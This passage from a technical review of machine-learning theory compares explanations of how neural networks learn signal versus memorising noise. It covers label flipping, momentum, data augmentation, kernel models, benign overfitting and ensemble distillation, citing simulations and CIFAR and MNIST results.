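The same pushes act on the signal coefficient, so their average alone does not explain why the signal keeps growing. The difference probably comes from how much the pushes fluctuate. With a squared activation, each step multiplies a coefficient by some factor. In the paper's main simulation, a push of weight one changes a noise coefficient by 12.5%. Nine pushes of 0.1 raise it by about 11.8%, and one push of 0.9 then lowers it by 11.25%, to slightly below its starting value. A noise coefficient can therefore hold its level only if the upward pushes slightly outweigh the downward ones. The signal coefficient receives the average of the pushes from all the examples. Because the examples' flips are independent,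 this average hardly fluctuates, and the small upward excess makes the signal grow exponentially.

On this reasoning, the benefit should fade as the steps get smaller, because the fluctuations shrink too. The theorem sets only an upper limit on the step size, so very small steps would be a useful test of the theorem.

The proof must also rule out that a chance run of unflipped labels pushes some noise coefficient out of balance. According to the proof, the squared distance between an example's noise response and a fixed level does not increase on average from one step to the next. A random quantity with this property is called a supermartingale. By Azuma's inequality, a standard result, a supermartingale that changes only a little at each step is very unlikely to end up far above its starting value. The noise responses therefore stay within a fixed range long enough for the signal to catch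 up. This can take a long time, roughly $1/(n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ times as many steps as plain gradient descent needs to fit the noise.

The main simulation used 200 training examples in 2,000 dimensions, with 10% flips. Plain gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero, but its noise coefficients far exceeded its signal coefficients and it did poorly on new data. With flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 while the signal coefficients and the test accuracy kept rising. At these settings $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 1.6, slightly above the nominal threshold. Plain gradient descent may still have memorised the noise because the noise vectors were eleven times as long as the signal, which gave them an early advantage.

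Huang and colleagues also varied the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10 and the number of examples from 100 to 700. Plain gradient descent failed where the theorem predicts, and randomly flipping labels gave perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings. The advantage persisted when 30% or 40% of labels were flipped, with higher powers in the activation, and in a three-layer network with the ordinary ReLU, which the theorem does not cover.

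### The same method on images

Huang and colleagues then planted noise in real images. They took 100 training images of zeros and ones from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and filled the borders with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 5. They scaled the digits down by a factor of 80, so the brightest pixel had a value of about 3.2. With 15% label flips, the network memorised less noise relative to the signal than under plain gradient descent, and it classified the 200 test images more accurately. Random flips also did better than plain gradient descent at every setting tested, with noise levels from 4 to 8 and scaling factors from 60 to 140.

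A similar test used 100 images of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, again with noise of level 5 and 15% flips. Each input had 6,144 numbers, twice as many as a CIFAR-10 image, which suggests that the noise was in a separate patch. Random flips again improved test accuracy.

These results show that the equations predict what small networks do on data built to match them. The border noise is unrelated to the digit, differs in every image and occupies its own region, as in the model. Natural photographs may not separate into signal and noise this cleanly. For example, the background of an aeroplane photograph is often sky, which recurs in other photographs and helps to predict the label.

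A third test, closer to ordinary practice, used VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class. The researchers added noise to the high-frequency components of each image's Fourier transform, which carry its fine detail. With 20% flips per step, test accuracy was higher at every noise level. The advantage grew with the noise, as the theory predicts. However, test accuracy alone does not show whether the network memorised less, and flips might help for other reasons.

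### Large steps that overshoot

Fluctuations are also central to *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023). Every example in their data contains a weak signal, and most also contain a strong one. With small steps, the network fits most examples using the strong signal, and its response to the weak signal stays near its initial level. Its accuracy is therefore about chance on new examples that contain only the weak signal.

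The conditions require the weak signal to satisfy $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2 \gtrsim 1$, up to logarithms, so its SNR is high enough that a network could learn it if the strong signal did not fit most of the examples first.

With large steps, the network's output on an example keeps jumping above and below its target of 1. The response to the strong signal stays bounded, so the upward and downward pushes on it must balance over time. Each push is the size of the error multiplied by the current response, and the response is larger when the output is too high. If the response is 1.2 during overshoots and 0.8 during undershoots, the undershoot errors must add up to 1.5 times the overshoot errors. This surplus of undershoot makes the response to the weak signal grow.

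The theorem assumes this oscillation instead of deriving it from the step size. At every step, the output on every example with the strong signal must differ from its target by at least some $\delta$ between 0.2 and 0.8. The weak signal's contribution to the output then reaches at least $\delta/4$ at some point in training.

In a simulation with 16 examples, two of them without the strong signal, the network learned the weak signal at a learning rate of 1.2 but not at 0.1. The weak signal was a fifth as long as the strong one, whereas the theorem allows at most a hundredth, and the learning rate of 1.2 was above the theorem's limit of 0.8 for this network, so the mechanism seems to work outside the proven conditions. Lu and colleagues say it would also help with a single signal at low SNR, but they state no theorem for that case.

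### A penalty on each example's gradient

Another approach is to slow noise memorisation directly. Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, add to the loss a penalty proportional to the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. In the two-patch model with a squared activation, a coefficient normally grows at a rate proportional to the squared length of its vector. The penalty reduces this rate by an amount proportional to the fourth power of that length, so it slows growth most for long vectors.

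Early in training, the penalty outweighs the growth of the noise coefficients if its strength $\lambda$ exceeds $m/\|\xi\|^2$, where $m$ is the number of filters per class. It outweighs the growth of the signal only if $\lambda$ exceeds $m/\|\mu\|^2$. If the noise vectors $\xi$ are ten times as long as the signal $\mu$, the second limit is 100 times the first, and for any $\lambda$ between them the signal grows while the noise shrinks.

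The theorem covers signals much shorter than the noise. If the penalty is applied only during the first part of training, the training loss falls to any chosen level and the test error tends to zero as the number of examples grows. Without the penalty, the training loss also falls, but the test error is at least 1/201, or about half a per cent. Because this lower bound is so small, the theorem alone does not show that plain gradient descent has a high test error.

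The simulation gives stronger evidence. With 20 examples in 400 dimensions, test accuracy with the penalty approached 100% at every noise level, including one where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was about 0.02. Without the penalty, it approached 100% only at the lowest noise level, where $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 5.

A penalty on the length of the average gradient did not help. A likely reason is that the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so each contributes little to the average. At the same strength, this penalty restrains each noise coefficient about $n$ times less, or 20 times less in the simulation.

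Meng and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0, 5, 10 or 15, and tested it on clean images. The penalty improved accuracy across the noise levels. Accuracy on clean images measures how well the network learned the digits, but not how much noise it memorised.

### Noise added for privacy

Differentially private gradient descent adds random noise to every gradient to protect individual records. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* proves that this noise can improve accuracy in a certain range of SNRs. The activation in its model raises small responses to a power $q$ of at least three and is linear above a low threshold. In plain gradient descent, a weak response to the signal grows slowly because the activation's slope is small there. The added noise moves the weights at random until some filter's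 response to the signal crosses the threshold. From then on the slope is one, so the small starting value no longer slows signal learning.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the range runs from $n^{-1/2}$ to $n^{-1/q}$. With 1,000 examples and $q = 3$, that is an SNR between about 0.03 and 0.1. In this range, plain gradient descent memorises the noise and ends with a test error of at least 11%. Private training has a test error of at most 1% if it stops early enough.

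The simulations used 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions:

| SNR | Plain gradient descent, test accuracy | Private gradient descent, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.075 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.045 | 75% | 95% |

The two methods differ only at the SNRs inside the predicted range for $q = 3$. The added noise may help mainly by offsetting a disadvantage that the powered activation creates. With an ordinary ReLU, the signal coefficient is about $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ times as large as a typical noise coefficient. This factor exceeds one throughout the range, so plain gradient descent should learn the signal too.

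Private training does not always help, either. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that a stochastic version needs a higher SNR than ordinary training to learn the signal, and that noise memorisation often persists.

### Momentum

With momentum, each step follows a weighted average of past gradients instead of the current gradient alone. Jelassi and Li (2022), in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning*, study data in which all examples share one feature, but a small fraction contain it only faintly. When the data has 10,000 dimensions, the feature is at least 100 times weaker in these examples than in the others. The network cubes its filters' responses, so a filter that has just learned the strong form produces at most a millionth as much output on the faint form.

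Plain gradient descent first learns the feature from the clear examples, whose weights in the gradient then shrink. The faint examples, which are mostly noise, dominate the remaining gradient. In 10,000 dimensions their SNR is about 0.1, and the theorem assumes only a handful of them, so $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is far below one and the network memorises them. With momentum, the large early gradients from the clear examples continue to influence later steps. These gradients all point along the shared feature, so the network keeps strengthening its response to that feature until it also recognises the faint form.

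Simulations with 20,000 examples in 30 dimensions agreed with this account. Both methods reached zero training loss and did well on clear test examples, but only momentum did well on faint ones.

To imitate faint examples in photographs, Jelassi and Li shuffled the colour channels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, in both the training and the test set. They then trained VGG-19, a larger version of VGG-16, until it fitted all the training images. Momentum raised accuracy on the shuffled test images from 34.80% to 53.30%, and overall accuracy from 68.33% to 79.47%. If the overall figures include the shuffled images, accuracy on the untouched ones also rose by about ten percentage points. The theory does not predict this second gain, because in its model networks trained with or without momentum classify clear examples perfectly, so faint features can explain at most part of the benefit.

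Momentum made little difference on purely Gaussian inputs labelled by another network, which supports the idea that its benefit depends on the structure of the data. On CIFAR-10, the benefit also largely disappeared at small and medium batch sizes once the researchers used data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Both techniques are common, so the benefit may matter less in practice than in the experiment.

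### Hiding features the network has learned

In the Allen-Zhu and Li model, each class has two features. Most examples are multi-view, which means that they contain both features, while in the remaining single-view examples only one is strongly present. A network that has learned one feature of a class does not learn the other, because only a few single-view examples still need it. Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, can increase the number of such examples. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, prove this for augmentations such as cropping, which sometimes remove a feature from the image. If cropping removes the wheels from a photograph of a car, for example, the network can only learn about headlights or windows from that image.

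The rough estimate from the two-patch model shows how this could work. With an SNR of 0.2, $q = 3$ and 50 unfitted examples out of 1,000, the second feature scored 0.4, below the threshold of one. If augmentation hides the first feature in a fifth of the other 950 examples, about 240 examples need the second feature at any given step. Its score rises to 1.9, so the network learns the second feature.

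In the theorem, a network trained with such augmentation learns both features of every class and correctly classifies nearly all single-view test examples, compared with about half without augmentation. The proof does not depend on how augmentation changes the input noise, so the benefit comes entirely from the features.

Augmentations that mix images have a different effect in this theory. Mixup blends two images and their labels. It strengthens the responses to features the network would have learned anyway, which helps with noisy test images but leaves accuracy on clean ones unchanged. CutOut masks a square of the image, and CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another, which both hides and mixes features. Li and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. The results for VGG-16 were:

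| Augmentation | Effect in the theory | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 63.69% | 50.65% |
| CutOut | hides features | 66.86% | 54.56% |
| Random cropping | hides features | 69.27% | 56.22% |
| Mixup | mixes features | 67.41% | 54.93% |
| CutMix | hides and mixes features | 71.53% | 59.13% |

These are natural images without planted noise, so the test is more realistic but harder to interpret. CutMix did best, as the theory suggests. However, Mixup beat CutOut on both datasets and gained about four percentage points on ordinary test images, where the theorem predicts no gain. Either the noise in ordinary test images matters more than the theorem assumes, or Mixup does something the model leaves out.

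FixMatch applies the same principle to unlabelled images. If the network is confident enough in its prediction for a lightly altered image, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label for a heavily altered copy. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training has two phases. The network first learns one feature per class from the labelled images, which lets it label unlabelled multi-view images correctly. The heavy alterations then sometimes hide that feature, so the network has to learn the other.

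With 10,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images and the whole training set as unlabelled data, FixMatch reached 77.25% test accuracy, against 63.77% for ordinary supervised training. Much of this gain could come from seeing more images. When both methods used the same 10,000 images, FixMatch reached 67.94% and supervised training 63.48%, a gain about a third as large.

In a more specific test, Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction, to place the mask over what the network already relied on. With 400 labelled images and a mask of 4 by 4 pixels, this raised accuracy from 48.65% to 52.71%. With a mask of 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, the gain was only about half a percentage point, presumably because a mask that large often covers the important region by chance. This pattern is good evidence that hiding a learned feature makes a network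 learn others in natural images. The experiment did not measure whether the network would otherwise have fitted the remaining images through their input noise.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models can learn both signal and noise where a classifier learns mainly one of them. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, prove this for two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, on two-patch data with a separate signal vector for each class. At the start of training, the diffusion model's responses to the signal $\mu$ and to a training example's noise $\xi_i$ change by

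$$\Delta\langle w,\mu\rangle \propto \|w\|^2\,\|\mu\|^2, \qquad \Delta\langle w,\xi_i\rangle \propto \frac{\|w\|^2\,\|\xi_i\|^2}{n}.$$

Neither rule contains the current response, so a large response grows no faster than a small one. Both responses grow at a steady rate, and their ratio approaches $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$.

In the classifier, by contrast, each response grows in proportion to its current size. If $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is 2, the signal response grows at twice the exponential rate of the noise response, so when the signal response has grown 1,000-fold, the noise response has grown about 32-fold. If it is one half, the noise response grows at twice the rate of the signal response. A small change in the SNR can therefore determine whether the classifier learns the signal or the noise, while it changes the proportions in a diffusion model only slightly. The classifier theorem is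 also sharper than earlier ones because its two conditions on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ differ only by a constant factor, with no logarithmic factors.

The theorems need the dimension $d$ to exceed about $n^7m^5$, which is extreme even by the standards of this literature. For 100 examples, that is $10^{14}$ even with a single filter. The diffusion model result also concerns a point on the training path where the gradient is zero, in a network that handles only one level of added noise.

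## Other theories of how learning and memorising coexist

In the two-patch model, every input contains a signal vector and a noise vector, and the SNR threshold determines which of them the network learns. Four other theories explain how a single model can learn a rule and store exceptions to it, without assuming this data structure. In all four, the exceptions are label noise, meaning labels that do not follow the rule, and input noise matters only because it lets the model tell training examples apart. The theories therefore apply less directly to Allen-Zhu and Li's single-view examples, whose labels are correct.

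### Many weak directions in linear regression

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, study perhaps the simplest model that can fit noisy labels perfectly. Each label is $x^\top\theta^*$ plus a random error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts $x^\top\theta$. When there are more parameters than examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit every label exactly. Their theorem is about the shortest one, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

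Strong and weak directions of the input take the place of signal and noise vectors. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. An error in $\theta$ along a strong direction changes most predictions, while an error along a weak one hardly matters. Two "effective ranks" measure how many weak directions remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

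If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ exceeds a certain constant times the number of examples $n$. If $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, fitting the label noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right),$$

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating $k^*$ coefficients from $n$ noisy examples, and the second is the cost of storing the noise.

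The second term comes from chance overlaps, as in Kou and colleagues' network. Suppose there are $p$ weak directions, each with variance $v$. The model stores each label error along the weak part of that example's input, so an error $e_i$ changes a new prediction by about $e_i/\sqrt{p}$. The changes from $n$ stored errors mostly cancel, leaving about $\sigma\sqrt{n/p}$, whose square is $\sigma^2 n/p$.

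Ignoring constants, the added error is about 2% of the noise variance with 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, and about 21% with only 5,000 weak directions. If all directions are equally strong and there are as many of them as examples, the added error is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance, and overfitting is harmful.

The weak directions must also have a small total variance. Together they act on the strong directions like a ridge penalty of size $pv$, where a ridge penalty is the usual penalty on large weights. If the strong directions have variance 1, the model shrinks their coefficients by a factor of about $n/(n+pv)$. In the example with 100,000 weak directions, the strong coefficients keep 99% of their size if each weak direction has a variance of 0.0001, but only 9% if each has a variance of 0.1.

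It is less clear how often real data meet both requirements. For a fixed distribution in infinitely many dimensions, the variances must decrease at almost exactly the rate $1/k$. The requirements are much easier to meet in a finite space with many more dimensions than examples, where a little noise of equal size in every direction is enough. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that such spaces might also be important for deep networks, but their theorem assumes that the inputs have independent components, so it does not cover networks even in the kernel regime. The choice of the shortest solution also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that when length is not Euclidean, whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

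### Rules and facts

In the linear theory, storing label noise is at best harmless. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026), storing random labels is part of the task. The inputs are Gaussian vectors $x$ in $d$ dimensions. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, the label follows a rule: it is the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ for a fixed vector $w_\star$. Otherwise the label is random, with either sign equally likely, and the model has to memorise it as a fact. The model is not told which labels are facts.

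The training data are the same as if a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the rule's labels had been flipped, but success is measured differently, by both how often the model follows the rule on new inputs and how often it reproduces the random labels on the training inputs. A linear classifier cannot do well on both. If its weights matched $w_\star$ perfectly, it would get only half of the facts right, and it can fit more of them only by rotating its weights away from $w_\star$.

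Kernel models have more room. A kernel $K(\rho)$ measures the similarity of two inputs from the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between them, and the model's output is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. In high dimensions, only two numbers determine how well the model does:

$$\mu_1^2 = K'(0), \qquad \mu_\star^2 = K(1)-K(0)-K'(0).$$

Two different random inputs are nearly at right angles, so their similarity depends almost entirely on the linear part of the kernel, whose strength is $\mu_1$. For an input compared with itself, $\rho$ is 1 and the non-linear part adds $\mu_\star^2$. The non-linear part can therefore change the output at a training input with almost no effect on outputs elsewhere. The model uses it to store facts and uses the linear part to learn the rule.

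The ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ and the ridge penalty $\lambda$ decide how the model shares its capacity between the two. For squared loss, the error on the rule is lowest when

$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right),$$

provided this gives a $\lambda$ of at least zero. The non-linear part thus acts as a built-in penalty on the linear part, just as the weak directions do in linear regression. If it supplies exactly the right amount, no explicit penalty is needed. The model then reproduces every fact and also has the lowest rule error that any of these kernels can reach. With 10% facts, this requires a ratio of 1.03, and with 50% facts a ratio of 0.44, however many examples there are.

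Above the best ratio, the model needs an explicit penalty to minimise the rule error, and that penalty keeps it from fitting some facts. Below the best ratio, it fits all the facts, but the built-in penalty is too strong and the rule error rises. Among kernels based on common activation functions, the ReLU kernel has a ratio of about 1.7 and the error function kernel about 3.3. With 10% facts, both are above the best value, but the ReLU kernel is closer to it. The pattern is similar with the hinge loss, except that no kernel achieves perfect recall and the lowest rule error at the same time.

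Memorising the facts adds little error on the rule in this model, but kernels learn the rule slowly. With 10% facts and 2.2 examples per dimension, the kernel's lowest error on the rule under squared loss is 20.8%, while the lowest any method could achieve is 20.1%. Once there is enough data, a further 100-fold increase cuts the kernel's error about tenfold and the best achievable error a hundredfold. Memorising does not cause the slow learning, because a kernel model that doesn't retain the facts is just as slow. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could reach the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

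They tested learned features on CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels on 1,228 photographs of cars, out of 6,144 training images. After training a convolutional network without a penalty, they froze its features and refitted only the last layer, using ridge penalties of various strengths. With the random features of an untrained two-layer network, the classifier with the best accuracy on cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the best classifier of cats and dogs still reproduced every car label.

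This test is easier than the theoretical model in one important respect, because a random label on a car does not contradict anything the network has learned about cats and dogs. In the Gaussian model, facts look like any other input, and half of them contradict the rule. Randomly relabelling some of the cats and dogs would match that model more closely.

### A signal channel and a reservoir

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, look for the division between learning and memorising in the errors a network makes on its training set. With one output per example, the errors on $n$ examples form a vector of $n$ numbers, and each direction in the space of these vectors is a pattern of errors across the training set. Training removes some patterns quickly, others slowly and some not at all.

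The theory uses the tangent kernel $K(t)$, a matrix whose entries give how much a gradient step on one training example changes the output on another at time $t$. Unlike in the kernel regime, this matrix may change a great deal during training. Let $g(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $P(t)$ the matrix that turns $g(0)$ into $g(t)$. The central quantity is

$$W = \int_0^T P(t)^\top K(t)\,P(t)\,dt.$$

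For a pattern $h$, the number $h^\top W h$ is the total loss that training would have removed if the initial gradient had been $h$ and the kernel had still changed as it did. The signal channel is the range of $W$, which contains the patterns on which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir is the null space of $W$, which contains those on which it removed none.

Nothing in the reservoir affects any test prediction, because a pattern from which training removes no loss never moves the weights and so cannot change the output on any input. Litman and Guo split the label noise into a part in the signal channel and a part in the reservoir. The reservoir part contributes nothing to the test error, even if the tangent kernel changes substantially. In one of their experiments, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size.

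However, the reservoir holds only noise that the network has not fitted. For squared loss, the definitions give $W = \frac{n}{2}(I - P^\top P)$, with $P$ taken at the end of training. A pattern that training leaves unchanged has a value of zero under $W$, and one that it removes completely has the largest possible value, $n/2$. Once a network reproduces every wrong label, the reservoir is therefore empty and all the label noise is in the signal channel. Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise in the reservoir, but under these definitions the reservoir cannot explain why fully memorised label noise would be harmless.

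A separate argument covers noise in the signal channel. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of examples. A real signal pushes the predictions the same way in every batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time $T$. Label noise pushes them in directions that vary from batch to batch, and these fluctuations grow only as $\sqrt{T}$. The noise also has a small systematic push, about $1/\sqrt{n}$ as large as a signal's, or 1% with $n = 10{,}000$ training examples.

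This bound assumes that an example's gradient would be nearly the same if the network had trained on other examples in its place. That assumption is unlikely to hold for a memorised example, whose gradient is close to zero if the network has trained on it and large if it has not. The argument is therefore more convincing for noise that the network has barely begun to fit.

Litman and Guo turn the same idea into a training rule. A parameter changes only if its average gradient over a batch is large compared with how much that gradient varies between examples. In a batch of 101 examples, the average must exceed a tenth of the standard deviation. On a modular division task, a small transformer trained with this rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 with the standard optimiser AdamW. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model on pairs of preferred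 and rejected answers, with the labels swapped in 30% of the pairs. The rule raised the model's accuracy at identifying the preferred answer from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results support favouring gradients that many examples share, which also drive signal learning in the two-patch model, but they are not evidence about the reservoir.

### Learning first, overfitting later

In the fourth theory, learning and memorising happen at different times. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network with $m$ neurons,

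$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle),$$

whose first-layer vectors $w_i$ always have length 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and each label is a function of $\langle u, x\rangle$ plus random noise. The direction $u$ plays the part of the signal. The ratio of examples to first-layer weights, $n/(md)$, stays fixed as the network grows. In the main example it is 0.3, or about 3.3 weights per example.

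If the second-layer weights $a_i$ start at about 1, training has three phases. In the first, the $w_i$ turn towards $u$, and the training and test errors fall together. This takes about the same time whatever the size of the network, and if the activation suits the rule, the test error reaches the lowest possible value. In the second phase, the test error stays roughly constant for a long time while the $a_i$ slowly grow. In the third, which begins after a time of order $m$, the network fits the label noise. The training error falls to zero, the test error rises, and the $w_i$ lose most of their alignment with $u$. Montanari and Urbani call this loss of alignment "feature unlearning". The final network does no better on new data than a kernel method with features fixed in advance.

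The size of the $a_i$ explains the delay. According to a 1996 theorem by Peter Bartlett, a network's ability to fit random labels is at most proportional to the average size of the $a_i$ times $\sqrt{d/n}$. At a fixed ratio of examples to weights, the $a_i$ must therefore grow to about $\sqrt{m}$ before the network can fit the noise, which is roughly a hundredfold increase with 10,000 neurons. But early on they rise by only about $1/m$ per unit of time, so the network learns $u$ long before it can memorise.

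A network whose second-layer weights $a_i$ start at about $\sqrt{m}$ can fit noise from the beginning. It quickly reaches the best linear approximation of the rule, then fits the noise without learning $u$. The lecture *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* (Montanari, 2025) recommends starting with small second-layer weights and stopping training early.

Montanari and Urbani conclude that larger networks overfit later. But they fix the ratio of examples to weights, so a network with twice as many neurons is also trained on twice as many examples. In the version of the proof Montanari presented in the lecture, the bound on the gap between training and test error depends on $n/d$ and on time, but not separately on the number of neurons. The extra data may therefore account for much of the delay.

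The proven part of the theory is also much weaker than the full account. It rules out substantial overfitting up to a time of about $m^{1/4}$, where $m$ is the number of neurons. For a network of 10,000 neurons, this time is about 10, whereas the predicted onset is on the order of 10,000. The rest of the account replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks with 32 to 512 neurons.

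### Telling the theories apart

| Theory | What separates learning from memorising | Effect of fitted label noise on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | strong and weak input directions | small if weak directions far outnumber examples and have little total variance |
| Rules and facts | linear and non-linear parts of the kernel, which share its capacity | no added cost at the best ratio, a trade-off otherwise |
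| Signal channel and reservoir | error patterns that training reduces or leaves alone, set by the tangent kernel's spectrum over time | can be harmful; only unfitted noise has exactly zero effect |
| Separate timescales | early and late training | harmful, because the network loses the feature |

The disagreement about harm comes partly from different settings. In linear regression, overfitting is benign only when there are many more weak directions than examples, while Montanari and Urbani's main example has only 3.3 first-layer weights per example. If the linear formula roughly applied to their network, they too would have found substantial harm.

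Training curves can show what a network fits first, but this does not separate the theories well, because gradient descent in linear regression also learns strong directions first. In the example with 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001 each, it fits the strong directions about 100 times as fast as the noise. The theories differ more in what happens to the rule once the network has fitted the wrong labels. In linear regression, the strong coefficients barely change at that point, whereas in Montanari and Urbani's network the feature itself fades. An experiment could test for this by fitting a new last layer to the network's features on clean data, before and after the network memorises the wrong labels. A large drop in accuracy would favour feature unlearning. The four-layer network trained on cats, dogs and cars kept features good enough for both tasks, which counts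 against unlearning there, but its random labels never contradicted the rule.

Other observations would each bear on only one theory. If a network reproduces all its wrong labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did, the exact reservoir cannot explain why it still predicts well. If the linear account is right, adding weak input directions while keeping the examples and the total variance in the weak directions fixed should reduce the harm from label noise. Changing only the kernel's ratio $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ would test the rules-and-facts account, which predicts how the balance between rule accuracy and recall should shift. On real photographs, Farné and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the width of a standard kernel, but the best width for the rule alone differed from the best width when every fact was memorised.

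## Ensemble and distillation experiments on image classifiers

In Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, so called because most examples contain several features that each suffice to classify them, a network's random starting weights determine which feature of a class it learns. An ensemble of separately trained networks therefore covers more features than any single member and classifies new examples better. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same pattern in ordinary image classifiers.

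### Five ways to use the same network

They trained residual networks (ResNets), a standard design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until training accuracy was close to 100%. ResNet-28-2, for example, has 28 layers of twice the standard width. For each design they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and compared the average accuracy of these single networks with four alternatives:

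- an ensemble, which averages the outputs of the ten;
- the sum of ten networks, trained from the start as one large network with a single loss;
- one network of the original size distilled from the ensemble, which means that it learns to match the ensemble's output probabilities on the same training images;
- one network distilled from another single network (self-distillation).

The third row of the table is a kernel model, whose features stay fixed during training.

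| Model, on CIFAR-100 | Single | Ensemble | One sum | Distilled | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four networks) | 83.81% | 83.56% |
| Kernel version of ResNet-10-4 | 31.90% | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% | 27.64% |

The ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2 networks beats its members by 4.75 percentage points. This advantage does not come only from the ensemble being ten times as large, because training the sum of the ten networks as one model gives worse results than training a single network.

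The theory explains why the sum gains nothing. In the two-layer model, a sum of ten networks is one network with ten times as many filters. Once some filters have learned wheels, too few unfitted cars remain for the others to learn headlights. In an ensemble, each network has its own loss, so a network whose initial weights favour headlights learns headlights, whatever the other nine have learned.

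Distillation shows that one network of the original size can hold much of what the ensemble has learned, although ordinary training does not achieve this. According to the theory, the ensemble's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. If a car's headlights look a little like a cat's eyes, the ensemble may output 90% car and 10% cat, and a student network can match the 10% only by learning the cat-eye feature. The student learns every feature in the proof, but in the experiments it recovered 56% of the ensemble's gain for ResNet-28-2 and 72% for ResNet-28-10.

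In self-distillation, the student should learn the features its own random initialisation favours and those its teacher learned. With two equally likely features per class, the two networks together cover three quarters of all features, so the student should get half of the ensemble's gain. Across the six network designs on CIFAR-100, the student got between 29% and 70% of that gain, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

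Allen-Zhu and Li also distilled the same ensemble of ResNet-28-2 networks into ten students. The students averaged 78.94%, and an ensemble of them reached 80.35%, a gain of 1.4 points instead of 4.75. This fits the claim that each student has already learned most of the features, but it is weak evidence because students trained to match the same teacher should resemble one another under almost any theory.

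All these networks were trained with random cropping and CutOut, which complicates the multi-view account. In the theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues, these augmentations make a single network learn both features of each class, so an ensemble would add almost nothing. Since the ensemble still gained 4.75 points, either the augmentations hide real features too rarely to have this effect or much of the gain has another source.

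### Kernel models

The kernel model in the table gained 6.4 points from ensembling, more than the ResNets did, so a gain from ensembling is not in itself evidence that networks learn different features. The kernel model differed from the ResNets in that training the sum worked better than ensembling and that distillation from the ensemble did not help.

Both results follow from the fixed features. Ten kernel models have ten different sets of random features, and an ensemble pools them. Training the sum of the models also pools them, but chooses all the weights jointly. A single kernel model has only its own set, so it cannot reproduce what the ensemble gains from the other nine.

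Self-distillation also mostly failed, though a kernel version of ResNet-16-2 improved from 68.32% to 70.61% on CIFAR-10. The baseline for the kernel models was the best of ten runs, while the baseline for the ResNets was the average, which makes the kernel models' gains look slightly smaller.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved that ensembling has no special advantage for models of this type. Each of their models draws more random features than there are training examples and fits all the labels with the smallest possible weights. With infinitely many features, its prediction for an input $x$ would be

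$$k(x)^\top K^{-1} y,$$

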